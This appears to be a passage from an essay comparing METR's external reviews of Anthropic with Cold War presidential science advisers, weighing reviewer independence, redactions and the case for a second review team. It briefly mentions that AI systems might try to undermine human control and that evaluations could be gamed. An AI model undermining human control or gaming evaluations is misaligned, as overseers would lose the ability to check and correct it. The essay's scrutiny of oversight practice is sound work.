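In both cases, the institution under review chooses its reviewers. Presidents appointed their science advisers, and Anthropic chose METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. METR meets the second condition fairly comfortably, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The social ties are closer. One member of the acceleration team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague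 without that conflict checked this person's work. Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote both the October review and the forecast behind *AI 2027*. Such reviewers have good reason to look for understated dangers, but they may share other assumptions with the people they review.

METR can publish much more than the presidents' advisers could. Those advisers gave their opinions in confidence, and officials could misreport them, as senators discovered in 1969 and 1970. METR stated its main conclusions freely, disclosed that Anthropic had made redactions, and reported that the company had dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Under the stricter terms of the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change any of their conclusions. A company deserves some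 credit for allowing a critical review to appear, but if another company vetoed one, the public might never know it existed.

Dissent is also easier than it was for the presidents' advisers, several of whom took the missile-defence dispute to Congress only after leaving government. METR criticises Anthropic and then returns to review it again. In May METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from automated research if it had seen only the company's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, and published its original review beside one that anticipated the company's corrections. But METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access, and it had warned in 2025 that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

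Belzer's team reworked part of RAND's bomber-basing study, and the Air Staff produced a rival analysis using secret data. By contrast, no second team has published an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from the files that METR saw. METR's *Updates* lists seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's reports and systems between October 2025 and November 2026, not counting the acceleration assessment. This experience probably makes METR a better reviewer, but an eighth review by the same organisation is not an independent check on the first seven.

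A second opinion matters more in assessing AI risk than in an ordinary audit, where two accountants with the same books and rules should arrive at roughly the same profit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. Two competent teams could therefore read the same files and disagree, and the public would learn something from their disagreement.

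Anthropic could have a second team check METR's estimate while keeping its own redactions in place. It could give the team the same files, have it choose its methods before reading METR's conclusions, and let it publish only its final estimate. If the second team also found that progress had roughly doubled, readers would have more reason to believe it. If it found an increase of only 1.3 times, they would know that the first estimate had depended heavily on judgement. Mowshowitz suggested instead that Congress should subpoena the full version. Congress could demand answers that METR cannot, but to understand them it would need something like the technical consultants Doty proposed after the missile-defence hearings.
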